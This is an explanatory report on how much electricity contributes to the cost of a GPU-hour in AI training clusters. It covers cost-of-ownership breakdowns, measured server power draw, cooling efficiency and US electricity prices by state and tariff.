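# Electricity's Share of GPU-Hour Cost in AI Training Clusters, and the Effect of Location

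## What goes into the cost of a GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (GPU) available for work for one hour. GPUs do most of the calculation in artificial intelligence, and companies that train AI models buy or rent GPU-hours by the million. The cost of a GPU-hour consists of the chip's loss of value, a share of the network and building costs, upkeep, staff and electricity. Electricity prices vary considerably by location, so they affect where companies build their data centers. How much they affect that choice depends on how large the electricity cost is relative to the other costs.

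### Chips, clusters and kilowatt-hours

A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which suits it to AI. Each training step gives the model a batch of data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce that error. A modern language model needs hundreds of thousands of these steps, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Modeling for Distributed DNN Training* (Svedas, Watson and colleagues, 2025), and a single step can take too long and need too much memory to run on one device. Engineers therefore split the work over many GPUs, which exchange results throughout the run, so the cost of a GPU-hour includes a fast network.

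The basic unit of hardware is the node, a box that holds several GPUs (commonly eight) along with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and network gear. A node draws 10 to 20 times the power of a traditional server, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). A group of nodes forms a cluster. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 packs 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into one rack. NVIDIA calls two of those GPUs and one CPU together a "superchip", so a figure per superchip is about double the figure per GPU.

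Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in kilowatts (kW). Energy is the amount it uses over time, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and is what the meter records. The US Energy Information Administration gives a household example in *Measuring electricity*, in which a 40-watt bulb that burns for five hours uses 0.2 kWh. A GPU that draws a steady 1 kW uses 1 kWh in an hour, so the two numbers are the same for a GPU-hour and easy to confuse.

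### The parts of the cost

Economists add up everything an owner pays over a system's life and call the result total cost of ownership. It has two halves, the purchases (capital expenditure) and the running costs (operating expenditure). *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) contains a compact estimate of both for one NVL72 rack in the United States:

| Purchases, per rack | | Running costs, per rack and year | |
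|---|---|---|---|
| Server rack with chips | $3.00 million | Electricity | $105,000 |
| Electrical systems | $0.53 million | Maintenance | $25,000 |
| Cooling | $0.38 million | Network | $20,000 |
| Building | $0.24 million | Other | $40,000 |
| Land | $0.12 million | | |
| Other | $0.24 million | | |
| **Total** | **$4.5 million** | **Total** | **$190,000** |

Epoch AI, a research group, also counts the cost of substations, fiber cables to other sites, property tax and water in its model of a data center with 1 gigawatt (a million kilowatts) of computing equipment.

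Some of these costs depend on one another. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (He, 2025) points out that the power draw of each server and rack determines how much electrical and cooling equipment the building needs. In the rack estimate, that equipment costs $0.91 million, a fifth of all purchases. This cost results from using power but isn't part of the electricity bill, so a lower electricity price doesn't reduce it.

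Depreciation makes purchases comparable with running costs by spreading the purchase price over the equipment's useful life. On the simplest schedule, an owner who pays $36,500 for equipment and retires it after five years has a depreciation cost of $7,300 a year.

Plain depreciation leaves something out, since the money tied up in the equipment could have earned a return elsewhere. Cost models often use a capital recovery factor instead: the fraction of the price that the equipment must earn each year to repay it with a return. For a life of *n* years and a yearly return *r*,

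capital recovery factor = r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Epoch AI spreads the cost of servers and network equipment over five years at a 6.4 percent cost of capital, which gives an annual cost of 0.24 times the purchase price. The factor for buildings is 0.13 because they last longer. Land does not wear out, so its annual cost is only the return that the money would have earned elsewhere.

The cost of a GPU-hour depends heavily on how long the chips last, which nobody knows very well. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume five years for AI servers and also test four years. They note reports of one to three years for some deployments and clear evidence of others running past five. In Epoch AI's model, the whole facility costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The power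 bill is the same in both cases, so electricity's share of the cost is nearly twice as large with the seven-year life.

### The electricity formula

The electricity part follows from four numbers:

**energy cost per GPU-hour = rated IT power per GPU × load factor × PUE × price per kWh**

*Rated information technology (IT) power per GPU* is the maximum power drawn by one GPU and its share of the processors, storage and switches that serve it. This is well above the rating of the chip alone. For GB200 systems, it is about three quarters higher, according to Epoch AI's figures.

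*Load factor* is the average power that the equipment draws divided by that maximum. The term needs some care. Utilities divide average load by the highest load that a customer actually reaches, and a customer who never reaches the full rating gets a higher figure that way. Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Headlines*, a study that a data center company funded, use this definition when they put data centers at 80 to 90 percent. Epoch AI calls its own figure, 71 percent of rated power, a "utilization rate". Smith and colleagues use "utilization" for something else again, the computing intensity of a server as a share of its maximum, and they convert it into power like this:

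average power = operational power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

Suppose a server draws 75 percent of its rated power when training, the middle of the range that Newkirk and colleagues report. Suppose also that its utilization is 80 percent and that it draws 20 percent of its rated power when idle, as Smith and colleagues assume for training. Its load factor, the average draw as a share of rated power, is then 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.64, or 64 percent. An analyst who uses the 80 percent utilization as the load factor in the cost formula overstates the electricity bill by a quarter.

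*PUE*, or power usage effectiveness, is a facility's total power divided by the power its IT equipment uses. A PUE of 1.25 means that cooling and electrical losses add a quarter to what the computers use, and 1.0 is the theoretical minimum. Climate accounts for much of the difference between sites, because facilities in cold regions can cool with outside air while those in hot, humid regions have to run chillers. PUE also varies with the season, so the energy bill should be calculated from the annual average, which Smith and colleagues estimate at about 1.14 for American AI facilities. Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 is for a facility at peak operation. A peak figure is useful for sizing a grid connection, but using this one in the cost formula would overstate the energy bill by more than a fifth.

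Some invented round numbers show how the formula runs. Take a rated IT power of 2 kW per GPU, a load factor of 0.8, a PUE of 1.25 and a price of 10 cents per kWh. The computing equipment draws 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 kW on average. The facility as a whole draws 1.6 × 1.25 = 2 kW for each GPU, which makes 2 kWh in an hour, and at 10 cents each that costs 20 cents. (The real figures for a GB200 GPU are not far off, at about 1.7 kWh and 14 cents.)

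The largest fixed cost is the chip with its share of the server and network, assumed earlier to cost $36,500. At a capital recovery factor of 0.24, that is $8,760 a year, or $1.00 an hour over the year's 8,760 hours. Of that dollar, 83 cents is straight-line depreciation and 17 cents is the return on capital. A $20,000 share of the building and its equipment, at a factor of 0.13, adds 30 cents an hour. Upkeep and staff add an assumed 10 cents.

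| Part (invented example) | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Chip, server and network | $1.00 |
| Building and electrical plant | $0.30 |
| Upkeep and staff | $0.10 |
| Electricity | $0.20 |
| **Total** | **$1.60** |

These costs are per hour that the chip is available, whether or not anyone uses it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula for an older NVIDIA chip and divides the result by the fraction of time the chip is in use to get the cost of a useful hour. With chips busy 70 percent of the time, a cost of $1.60 would become $2.29. This adjustment is right for the purchases but slightly overstates the cost of electricity, since an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one.

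### Three questions that sound alike

The question of how much electricity matters to the cost of a GPU-hour has at least three meanings, and the answers differ greatly even for the same cluster.

Electricity's share can mean its share of average cost, which in the invented example is 20 cents out of $1.60, or 12.5 percent. People often confuse this with its share of running costs, which is much larger. Newkirk and colleagues describe electricity as the primary operating cost of a data center, and the rack estimate is consistent with this, with electricity making up $105,000 of the $190,000 in yearly running costs, or 55 percent. But running costs exclude the $4.5 million of purchases, so electricity can easily be the largest monthly bill and still be a small part of the cluster's total cost.

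The cost of a GPU-hour can also mean its marginal running cost, which is what an owner saves by switching off a GPU for an hour. Switching it off doesn't recover the purchase price or reduce the cost of staff and the building. The saving is almost entirely the 20 cents of electricity, so electricity's share of this cost is close to 100 percent. An owner with no better use for the chip or the power should therefore keep an old chip running as long as someone will pay more than 20 cents an hour for it, even if that price would never have justified buying it.

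Idling a chip for an hour may save less than 20 cents. Large customers usually pay partly for energy and partly for the highest power they draw in a billing period (a demand charge), and idling one chip for an hour does not lower that charge if the cluster reaches the same peak anyway. An idle chip also still draws power. If it draws 20 percent of its rated power, the saving in the example is 15 cents.

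The remaining meaning is how much the cost would change if the company built the same cluster somewhere else. If power cost 5 cents at another site instead of 10, the electricity part would fall from 20 cents to 10, and the total from $1.60 to $1.50, a cut of about 6 percent. As a rule of thumb, the percentage change in total cost is electricity's share times the percentage change in its price, here 12.5 percent times one half.

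The rule holds only if nothing else differs between the sites, and something usually does. If the cheap site is hot and its PUE is 1.4, the saving shrinks from 10 cents to just under 9. If construction there costs a third more, the building part rises by 10 cents, which cancels the saving. Taxes, land and wages also vary with location, as Epoch AI notes of its own model. The date when the chips can start work varies too. Newkirk and colleagues estimate the value of the computing a company forgoes while it waits for power, and add it to the cost of energy to get a "speed-adjusted" cost for each way of supplying a site. The electricity price is therefore only one part of the comparison, and a 50 percent discount on power lowers the cost of computing by far less than 50 percent.

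### Four payers and one power bill

Published figures for electricity's share also disagree because different people pay for the same GPU-hour, and each divides the power bill by a different total. The table shows these shares for the NVL72 rack, based on its $105,000 electricity bill. Purchases are converted into yearly costs with Epoch AI's factors, 0.24 for the server rack and 0.13 for everything else. The arithmetic is rough (for example, it treats land like a building), but the gaps between the rows are much larger than its errors.

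| Payer | What the total includes | Yearly total per rack | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building's operator | Land, building, electrical plant, cooling, electricity | $0.30 million | 35% |
| Chips' owner | The same, plus chips, network and upkeep | $1.1 million | 10% |
| Renter of GPU-hours | The cloud company's list price | $6.6–10.1 million | 1.0–1.6% |
| Developer who rents | The rent, plus researchers and other spending | $9.5–14.4 million | 0.7–1.1% |

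Electricity is a very large cost for a company that owns only the building and rents space to tenants who bring their own chips. It is a smaller share of the tenants' costs, because they spend several times as much on chips as on space and power combined.

The renter's row is only a rough guide, because it uses the on-demand prices that three cloud companies quoted in October 2025. These were $10.50 to $16 per GPU-hour, at least six times the owner's cost. Part of that gap is profit, and part pays for software, overheads and idle machines, which the rack estimate leaves out. Customers on long contracts also get discounts, and electricity's share doubles for a customer who pays half the list price. But the discount would have to be more than 80% to bring the renter's share up to the owner's.

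For the developer's row, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion, or 70 percent, on computing. Those figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. Stock market filings give firmer numbers for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, where computing made up about 57 and 62 percent of spending, respectively, in parts of 2025. Developers spend the rest on staff and other things, so electricity is a smaller share of their total spending than of their computing costs.

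For a developer that owns its chips, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts energy at 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing a model, hardware at 47 to 64 percent, and research staff, including their equity in the company, at 29 to 49 percent. This energy share is several times the one in the table's last row, even though the total here also includes research staff. The difference comes mostly from how the hardware is priced. The 2024 study spreads the purchase price of the chips over their use, while the table uses list rents, which include the cloud company's margin.

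## How much electricity a GPU-hour uses: specifications and measurements

NVIDIA rates a GB200 GPU at 1.2 kW. A company that installs one needs a power connection of about 2.9 kW, because the equipment around the chip also draws power. A facility draws less on average than its maximum, so the meter records about 1.7 kWh per GPU over a typical hour.

### From the chip to the whole facility

A chip's rating, or thermal design power, is the most heat that its cooling system has to remove under any workload. Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the rating also serves as the chip's maximum power draw. Epoch AI starts from this kind of rating and works outward with three multipliers:

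| Equipment | Multiplier | Running total per GPU | Share of facility's peak power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | | 1.20 kW | 41% |
| Rest of the server (CPUs, links between chips, storage) | 1.53 | 1.84 kW | 22% |
| Other IT equipment (switches between servers, management servers) | 1.14 | 2.09 kW | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 1.40 | 2.93 kW | 29% |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. The GPU accounts for about two fifths of the facility's peak power, so multiplying GPU-hours by the chip's rating leaves out more than half of the total.

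The multipliers are not equally well supported. The 1.53 comes from NVIDIA's specifications for the NVL72 rack and the 1.14 from its reference design for a cluster of those racks, so both apply to the right equipment but are design figures, not measurements. The 1.4 averages two more general figures: 1.44 for sites above 30 megawatts, from the Uptime Institute's data center surveys, and 1.35 for sites with several types of NVIDIA chip, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the Uptime figure is an average PUE, and the peak is probably slightly higher because cooling equipment works hardest on hot summer days. *Methodology* also notes that the largest cloud companies run more efficient buildings, and it uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon. Using 1.2 instead of 1.4 lowers the total from 2.93 to 2.51 kW.

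Confusing the GPU with the two-GPU superchip can cause a larger error than any of this. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources that write of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

### Peak power and average power

Transformers, cables and backup generators must be able to carry the facility's peak draw, even if that peak occurs for only a few hours a year. In their 2026 model of data center power supply, Newkirk and colleagues multiply the highest IT load by a PUE that the site exceeds in only 1 percent of hours, then add a 5 percent margin. For 100,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 GPUs, this comes to about 131 megawatts, while the average draw, at a PUE of 1.14, would be about 104 megawatts.

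The electricity bill depends mostly on the average. The 2.93 kW figure is a worst case in which every chip runs at its rating, along with all the equipment around it, while the cooling plant is under full load. For its yearly cost model, Epoch AI instead uses a load factor of 71 percent, which is the average of four estimates collected by the energy researcher Tyler Norris, and an annual PUE of 1.14:

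2.09 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 = 1.69 kWh per GPU-hour

(This 1.14 is unrelated to the 1.14 for other IT equipment.) At the running example's price of 8.34 cents per kWh, the electricity costs 14 cents. Using the peak figure would give 24 cents, which is 73 percent too high.

National and global totals based on rated power can also be mistaken for actual consumption. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 at full rating at once would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. If the GB200 averages held for all of them, actual consumption would be closer to 17 gigawatts.

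In the GB200 example, average draw is 58 percent of the peak. A rough check on this is Smith and colleagues' estimate that American data centers use around 50 percent of the grid capacity they request, though they describe the evidence as poor. Companies request some spare capacity above their expected peak, so the two figures are reasonably close.

The load factor is the shakiest number in the calculation. Using the 80 percent that Smith and colleagues, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, give for training servers would produce 1.9 kWh per GPU-hour, but that figure is a utilization. The earlier conversion assumed that a working server draws 75 percent of its rating. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) sets this at 70 percent, so the load factor is

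0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.60

and the GB200 GPU uses 1.43 kWh, or 12 cents' worth.

For future years, the 2024 report varied the working draw from 60 to 80 percent of the rating and the utilization from 75 to 85 percent. The lowest pair of values gives a load factor of 50 percent, and the highest gives 71 percent, the same as Epoch AI's figure. Berkeley Lab's assumptions therefore give a range of about 1.2 to 1.7 kWh, with the running example at the top. The lab chose 70 percent partly because some workloads don't keep the hardware fully busy. A cluster that runs only large training jobs probably belongs in the upper part of the range.

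### What meters recorded on H100 servers

The 70 percent comes from measurements reported in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024), of a server with eight H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory. NVIDIA rates this server at 10.2 kW. The team measured power at the rack's distribution units, which supply the whole server, so the readings include its CPUs, memory and fans.

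They trained ResNet, an image classifier, twice on the same task, first with batches of 512 images and then with batches of 4,096. They also trained a system that answers questions about pictures, built on the 13-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. In addition, they ran a stress test that filled 90 percent of the GPUs' memory and made the GPUs multiply matrices continuously, first alone and then alongside a similar test on the CPUs.

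| Workload | Reported GPU utilization | Median draw | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | | 1.86 kW | 18% |
| ResNet, batch of 512 | 36% | 4.68 kW | 46% |
| ResNet, batch of 4,096 | 77% | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| Llama 2 | 93% | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| Stress test, GPUs only | 100% | 7.97 kW | 78% |
| Stress test, GPUs and CPUs | 100% | 8.43 kW | 83% |

Even a stress test written to draw as much power as possible never took the server above 8.48 kW. This is well below the server's rating, probably because manufacturers generally add up the ratings of all the components, which don't all reach their maximum together. The language model came within about half a kilowatt of the stress test, so real training can get close to the server's practical maximum.

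Planning a building around the rating can leave power capacity unused. The Brookhaven racks each hold five of these servers, with a total rating of 51 kW plus a margin for redundancy. Six servers at the highest measured draw would also need 51 kW, so Latif and colleagues conclude that each rack could take a sixth.

Measurements of a single server don't capture the power use of many servers that work on one model and spend part of their time exchanging data. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the Brookhaven data with readings that the company Sustainable Metal Cloud submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark. These readings were taken about every two seconds and cover the same type of server in groups of up to 64 (512 GPUs).

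The larger runs drew about as much power per server as the single server did. Training a model the size of GPT-3 on 64 servers drew an average of 7.67 kW per server and a maximum of 8.45 kW. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on eight servers drew 7.73 kW on average. The highest average in the dataset, 7.79 kW or 76 percent of the rating, came from the Brookhaven Llama run. The highest single reading was 8.76 kW. One run on 64 servers averaged only 5.91 kW, but it lasted about two minutes, and starting up and finishing probably took much of that time.

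Power draw also varies widely within a run. During language model training, all the servers drop to lower power together when they exchange results or load data. The study estimates that the draw of an 80,000-chip cluster would swing by about 24 megawatts within 20 milliseconds. Such swings can cause problems for the local grid, but they don't complicate the energy calculation, because the averages already include the dips.

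### From 7.3 kW to 1.04 kWh

Many cost models need one number for an H100 server, and a common choice is 7.3 kW. It is a prediction from a statistical model that Newkirk and colleagues fitted to the combined data in 2025. In the model, a server's average draw starts at its idle power and climbs toward a limit as the computing load grows. For language models, the fitted equation is

average draw in kW = 1.86 + 6.89 × log(*x*) / (5.11 + log(*x*))

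where *x* is the number of arithmetic operations per server in one training step. The most demanding run in the data had an *x* of about 6 × 10¹⁸. Its logarithm to base 10 is 18.8, and the equation then gives 7.3 kW.

Dividing by eight GPUs and multiplying by Berkeley Lab's PUE for AI facilities gives the energy for one H100:

7.3 kW ÷ 8 × 1.14 = 1.04 kWh per GPU-hour

The study also compared the model's accuracy with that of estimates based on ratings. Estimates based on the server's rating differed from the measured energy by 37 percent on average, and estimates based only on the GPUs' ratings differed by 27 percent. The model was off by about 11 percent, and by about 5 percent on four runs not used to fit it. In the study's example, training on 20,000 H100s for 90 days uses 49 million kWh by the model's estimate and 68 million by the server rating. At 8.34 cents per kWh, the difference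 is about $1.6 million.

The figure of 1.04 kWh is approximate. For the most demanding run, the measured power was 7.79 kW, higher than the model's 7.3 kW, and using the measurement raises the result to 1.11 kWh. However, 7.3 kW describes a server that is training. If the server is idle for a fifth of the year, the average over all hours falls to about 0.89 kWh. This second correction is larger, and it belongs in the cost of a GPU-hour because this report's definition includes idle hours. Newkirk and colleagues leave it out of their later model because they assume that the cluster trains almost continuously.

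The H100 measurements give some support to the GB200 estimate. The H100 server drew 7.3 kW of its rated 10.2 kW, or 72 percent. If a GB200 system behaved the same way during training, it would use about 1.7 kWh in an hour of uninterrupted work, but that similarity is an assumption. The GB200 figure combines the system's own specifications with a load factor from elsewhere. The H100 figure comes from meter readings, but of an older system and in runs that lasted from minutes to about a day. The largest commercial runs use tens of thousands of GPUs for months, and Newkirk and colleagues warn that clusters of that size may behave differently.

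### Idle chips and busy chips

Training clusters are idle more often than their cost would suggest. Smolaks (2025), in *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, lists several reasons, including gaps between projects and broken hardware. Meta reported 419 component failures in a 54-day run on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Developers also pause training every few minutes to save a copy of the model, which limits how much progress they lose in a failure.

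Berkeley Lab's figure for idle draw, 20 percent of the rating, is the Brookhaven measurement rounded up. Idle draw may be higher in commercial data centers. Some industry experts told Smith and colleagues it could reach 50 percent, because operators change the power settings to keep servers ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chip maker confirmed the 20 percent figure but could not say what customers do with the machines after installation.

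This uncertainty matters little for training. If idle draw were 50 percent of the rating instead of 20, the load factor in the lab's formula would rise from 60 to 66 percent and the GB200's energy from 1.43 to 1.57 kWh. The uncertainty matters far more for servers that answer users' queries, which Smith and colleagues expect to have a utilization of only 20 percent in 2030. The same change in idle draw would raise their load factor from 30 to 54 percent.

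The utilization figure that GPU software reports is not a reliable guide to power draw. Smolaks explains that it measures the share of a chip's processing units that are active at a given time, whatever they are doing. A GPU can show 100 percent utilization while it only moves data in and out of memory, which takes much less power than calculation. The mismatch is smaller in the Brookhaven table, where reported utilization rose by a factor of 2.6 from the small-batch ResNet run to the Llama run, while power rose by a factor of 1.7.

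Another measure, model FLOPS utilization, compares the calculations a training run completes with the most the chips could do in theory. Well-optimized runs reach 35 to 45 percent. The measure is useful for judging efficiency, but using it as a load factor would badly understate the electricity bill, because chips waiting for data still draw considerable power. Accurate cost figures require metering the whole cluster.

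### Climate and cooling

Location most directly affects the remaining factor, PUE. For its 2024 report, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory simulated a year of cooling with hourly weather from 965 American weather stations. It ran about a million simulations, covering nine cooling systems in different types of facility, each under 50 sets of operating conditions. Well-run facilities in favorable climates had the lowest PUEs, and inefficient ones in hot, humid places had the highest.

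The type of facility affected PUE more than the cooling system did. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers had an average PUE of 1.45 in 2024, against about 1.14 for AI facilities. AI facilities had a lower PUE partly because many of them cool their chips with liquid. Liquid cooling can use warmer water than air cooling, and outside air can cool warm water for much of the year without a chiller. This also narrows the gap in PUE between cold and hot places.

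Those are simulated values, and the lab's model assumes that equipment runs as designed. The lab acknowledges in the 2024 report that this is rarely true, citing rooms where one air conditioner adds moisture while its neighbor removes it. To allow for this, the lab used efficiency data from earlier, less efficient years and took the middle of the resulting range. Company figures suggest that the estimate is at least achievable, since Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

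The GB200 GPU in the running example would use 1.62 kWh per hour at a PUE of 1.09 and 1.78 kWh at a PUE of 1.2, a difference of 1.4 cents per hour. At an annual PUE of 1.4, which would be poor for a new AI facility, it would use 2.08 kWh, and the site would pay almost 4 cents more per hour than at 1.09. A site in a hot location can lower its electricity use by evaporating water to carry heat away, but where water is scarce, the operator may have to use dry cooling and accept a higher PUE.

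PUE can also mislead when comparing sites. An air-cooled H100 server contains a dozen fan modules, and their electricity counts as IT power because it passes through the server's power supply. With liquid cooling, pumps outside the server do much of the fans' work, and their electricity counts as overhead. Switching to liquid cooling could therefore reduce a company's total electricity use but worsen its PUE. Total kWh per GPU-hour is a safer basis for comparison.

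### Newer chips use more power per hour and less per calculation

Each recent generation of NVIDIA hardware has needed more power per GPU. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an eight-GPU server was rated at 6.5 kW with A100 chips, 10.2 kW with H100s and 12.2 kW with the B100 class. Rated server power per GPU thus rose from 0.8 to 1.5 kW, and it is 1.84 kW for the GB200.

Power per rack has grown even faster than power per chip, because racks now hold more chips. *From Chips to Grids* (Nowicka, 2026) gives 5 to 15 kW for a rack in a traditional data center and 30 to 120 kW for an AI rack, and some designs go higher. By Epoch AI's multipliers, the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack and the equipment around them are rated at about 132 kW in total.

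Public energy estimates are somewhat behind the newest hardware. In June 2026, Smith and colleagues treated all advanced GPUs shipped after 2026 as equivalents of the B300, the successor to the GB200's chip, even though NVIDIA had already published specifications for its next generation, Rubin. They reasoned that power grows with the area of silicon and that the supply of silicon limits the whole market. For any newer rack, the method used here gives a quick estimate of electricity use per GPU-hour by multiplying the rack's rated power by 0.92 (1.14 × 0.71 × 1.14) and dividing by the number of GPUs. The estimate is accurate only if the new rack has similar overheads and a similar load factor.

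A GPU that draws more power can still use less electricity per calculation. A GB200 GPU uses about 1.6 times as much energy per hour as an H100 (1.7 kWh against 1.04), so it uses less energy per calculation if it does more than 1.6 times as much work in that hour. If it did twice as much, the energy per calculation would fall by almost a fifth. Smith and colleagues find that successive generations do complete more computations per unit of energy, but that demand for computing has grown faster, so total consumption keeps rising.

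The same thing can happen on a single machine. When Latif and colleagues raised the ResNet batch size from 512 to 4,096, the server's median power draw rose by a third, so each GPU-hour used more electricity. But training finished in about 5 hours instead of 27, and the whole job used 30 kWh instead of 123.

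## What a kilowatt-hour costs in the United States: official prices and tariffs

In August 2026, US industrial customers paid an average of 9.64 cents per kWh, commercial customers 14.47 cents and households 18.16 cents, according to the Energy Information Administration (EIA)'s *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). At those prices, the 1.7 kWh that a GB200 GPU uses in an hour costs 16, 25 or 31 cents. The running example's price of 8.34 cents per kWh is lower than all three. August is an expensive month, but the example's price is also below the industrial average for January to March, which was 8.94 cents.

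EIA calculates average prices by dividing utilities' revenue from each customer class by the kWh sold to that class, so the prices include fixed fees and every other charge on the bill. Each price is an average of what existing customers paid, not a rate that a new customer can request from a utility.

### Prices by state and class

| Cents per kWh | Residential | Commercial | Industrial | Industrial, a later month |
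|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.83 | 13.97 | 8.94 | 9.64 (August) |
| Texas | 15.80 | 8.74 | 6.90 | 6.33 (May) |
| Virginia | 16.19 | 11.52 | 10.28 | 9.98 (August) |
| Georgia | 14.49 | 11.93 | 7.61 | 13.05 (August) |
| Washington (May) | 14.95 | 11.72 | 7.24 | |
| California (December 2025) | 34.71 | 26.92 | 19.86 | |

Unless the table gives another month, the first three columns are EIA averages for January to March 2026, taken from HiInformation's *Texas Electricity Rates* and the same site's pages on Virginia and Georgia. The Washington row comes from Outage Pro's *Electricity Rates in Washington (May 2026)* (2026), which also republishes EIA data, and the later months for individual states come from Outage Pro's pages on Texas, Virginia and Georgia. The California row is older and less direct, coming from The Million Dollar Way's *Electricity Rates By State* (2026), a blog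 post that copies an EIA table. It is consistent with earlier and later official figures. California's industrial price averaged 21.53 cents in 2024, and its average price across all customers was 29.02 cents in August 2026, the highest in the contiguous United States.

Georgia's industrial price was 13.05 cents per kilowatt-hour in August, but according to EIA it was 7.61 cents at the start of 2026 and averaged 7.21 cents over 2024. Treating the August price as typical would put the electricity for a GB200 GPU-hour at 22 cents instead of 13. Because a cluster runs all year, an average over a full year, or at least several months, is a better guide than a single month.

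It isn't obvious whether the commercial or the industrial column applies to a data center. EIA counts data centers as commercial customers, along with offices, schools and shops, but cost models usually take the industrial price because a large data center uses power much more like a factory than like a shop. Virginia's prices give some support to this choice. EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) reports that commercial sales in the state, which has a large concentration of data centers, grew by nearly 30 million megawatt-hours between 2019 and 2025. Commercial customers nationally pay far more than industrial ones, but in Virginia in 2024 they paid slightly less, 8.72 cents compared with 8.99 cents, probably because very large data centers pulled the commercial average down. By early 2026 Virginia's commercial price was again higher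 than its industrial price.

Even the industrial average describes customers far smaller than an AI cluster. The average American industrial customer uses 81,834 kWh a month, according to Outage Pro's Virginia page. One NVL72 rack of 72 GPUs uses about 89,000 kWh, including its share of cooling and other equipment. In Texas, the average industrial customer used 39,027 kWh a month in 2024, according to EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, which is about as much as 32 GPUs use. A site that peaks at 1 gigawatt and averages 58 percent of that, as in the GB200 example, uses about as much electricity as 5,000 average American industrial customers.

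### Why households pay about twice as much

The largest reason is the local network. High-voltage lines carry power to a substation near a town, and from there it reaches each house over many miles of smaller lines, poles and transformers. A large data center usually connects at high voltage and has its own substation, so it uses little or none of the local network. State of Maine's *Electricity Prices* splits a household bill about equally between supply (generating the power) and delivery (wires, poles and upkeep). Half of the national residential price is 9.1 cents, close to the industrial price. The match is partly luck, because factories also pay for high-voltage lines and Maine isn't typical of the country, but it shows the rough size of the effect.

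Delivery costs can differ within a single utility's service area. Seattle City Light, the city's public utility, charges customers in some suburbs an extra 0.05 to 0.37 cents per kWh, depending on the project, to pay for putting lines underground.

Households also use power unevenly. VPAP's *Electric Power Pricing*, from the Virginia Public Access Project, attributes their higher price to demand that is small and hard to predict. A utility has to build lines for the highest load they will carry, and it then spreads the cost over the kWh that flow through them. Suppose the equipment costs $10 a month for each kW it can carry. A house that averages 20 percent of its peak takes 146 kWh a month per kW, so the equipment costs 6.8 cents per kWh. A cluster that averages 80 percent of its peak takes 584 kWh, and the same equipment costs 1.7 cents. (The real gap is smaller, because neighbors don't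 all reach their peaks at the same moment and can share a line.)

Metering and billing add a little more. If they cost $10 a month for every customer, they would add 0.9 cents per kWh for a household using the national average of 1,152 kWh a month, and about 0.01 cents per kWh for the average industrial customer.

The residential price applies to a GPU that someone runs at home. A desktop computer with one powerful graphics card might draw 0.6 kW, so at 18.16 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an hour of training costs about 11 cents. In summer an air conditioner has to remove the heat, which might add a third to the cost. In winter the heat replaces some of the home's heating. A GB200 can't be run at home because its 132-kilowatt rack needs liquid cooling and more power than a street of houses typically uses.

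The average price includes the fixed monthly fee, which the household pays with or without the computer, so each extra hour of use adds only the per-kWh charge. Some utilities also raise the rate per kWh once a household passes a monthly threshold. A 0.6 kW machine running continuously uses 438 kWh a month, over a third of an average household's consumption, and could easily push the household past that threshold.

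Differences between neighboring utilities can also outweigh differences between states. Customers of the public utility in Chelan County, Washington, paid 3.67 cents per kWh in 2024, which is about a quarter of the state's 2026 residential average and less than the average American factory pays.

### The parts of a large customer's bill

A household bill is mostly one rate multiplied by the kWh used, but large customers pay several separate charges. The *energy charge* covers fuel and the running of power plants, and depends on the kWh used. The *capacity charge* pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand, and the *transmission charge* pays for high-voltage lines. The *demand charge* mostly covers the local network and depends on the customer's own highest load in the billing period. Utilities generally bill the capacity, transmission and demand charges per kW. City of Columbus'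 *DOP Electricity Rates, Effective August 1, 2026* (2026) lists all four charges in separate columns for the Ohio city's large customers.

Because some charges depend on kW and others on kWh, the average price depends on how steadily the customer uses power. A month has about 730 hours, so

average price per kWh = energy charge + monthly charges per kW ÷ (730 × load factor)

Suppose a utility charges 5 cents per kWh for energy and $20 a month per kW for everything else. A customer with a load factor of 90 percent pays an average of 8.0 cents per kWh. Under the same tariff, the average is 9.6 cents at a load factor of 60 percent and 14.1 cents at 30 percent.

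This formula uses the utilities' definition of load factor, which is based on the customer's own highest load. A cluster that stands idle for two weeks between projects therefore pays more per kWh than one that trains around the clock, because the same charges per kW are spread over fewer kWh. The sudden power swings of AI training affect the bill less than they affect the grid, because utilities commonly average demand over 15 or 30 minutes before identifying the peak.

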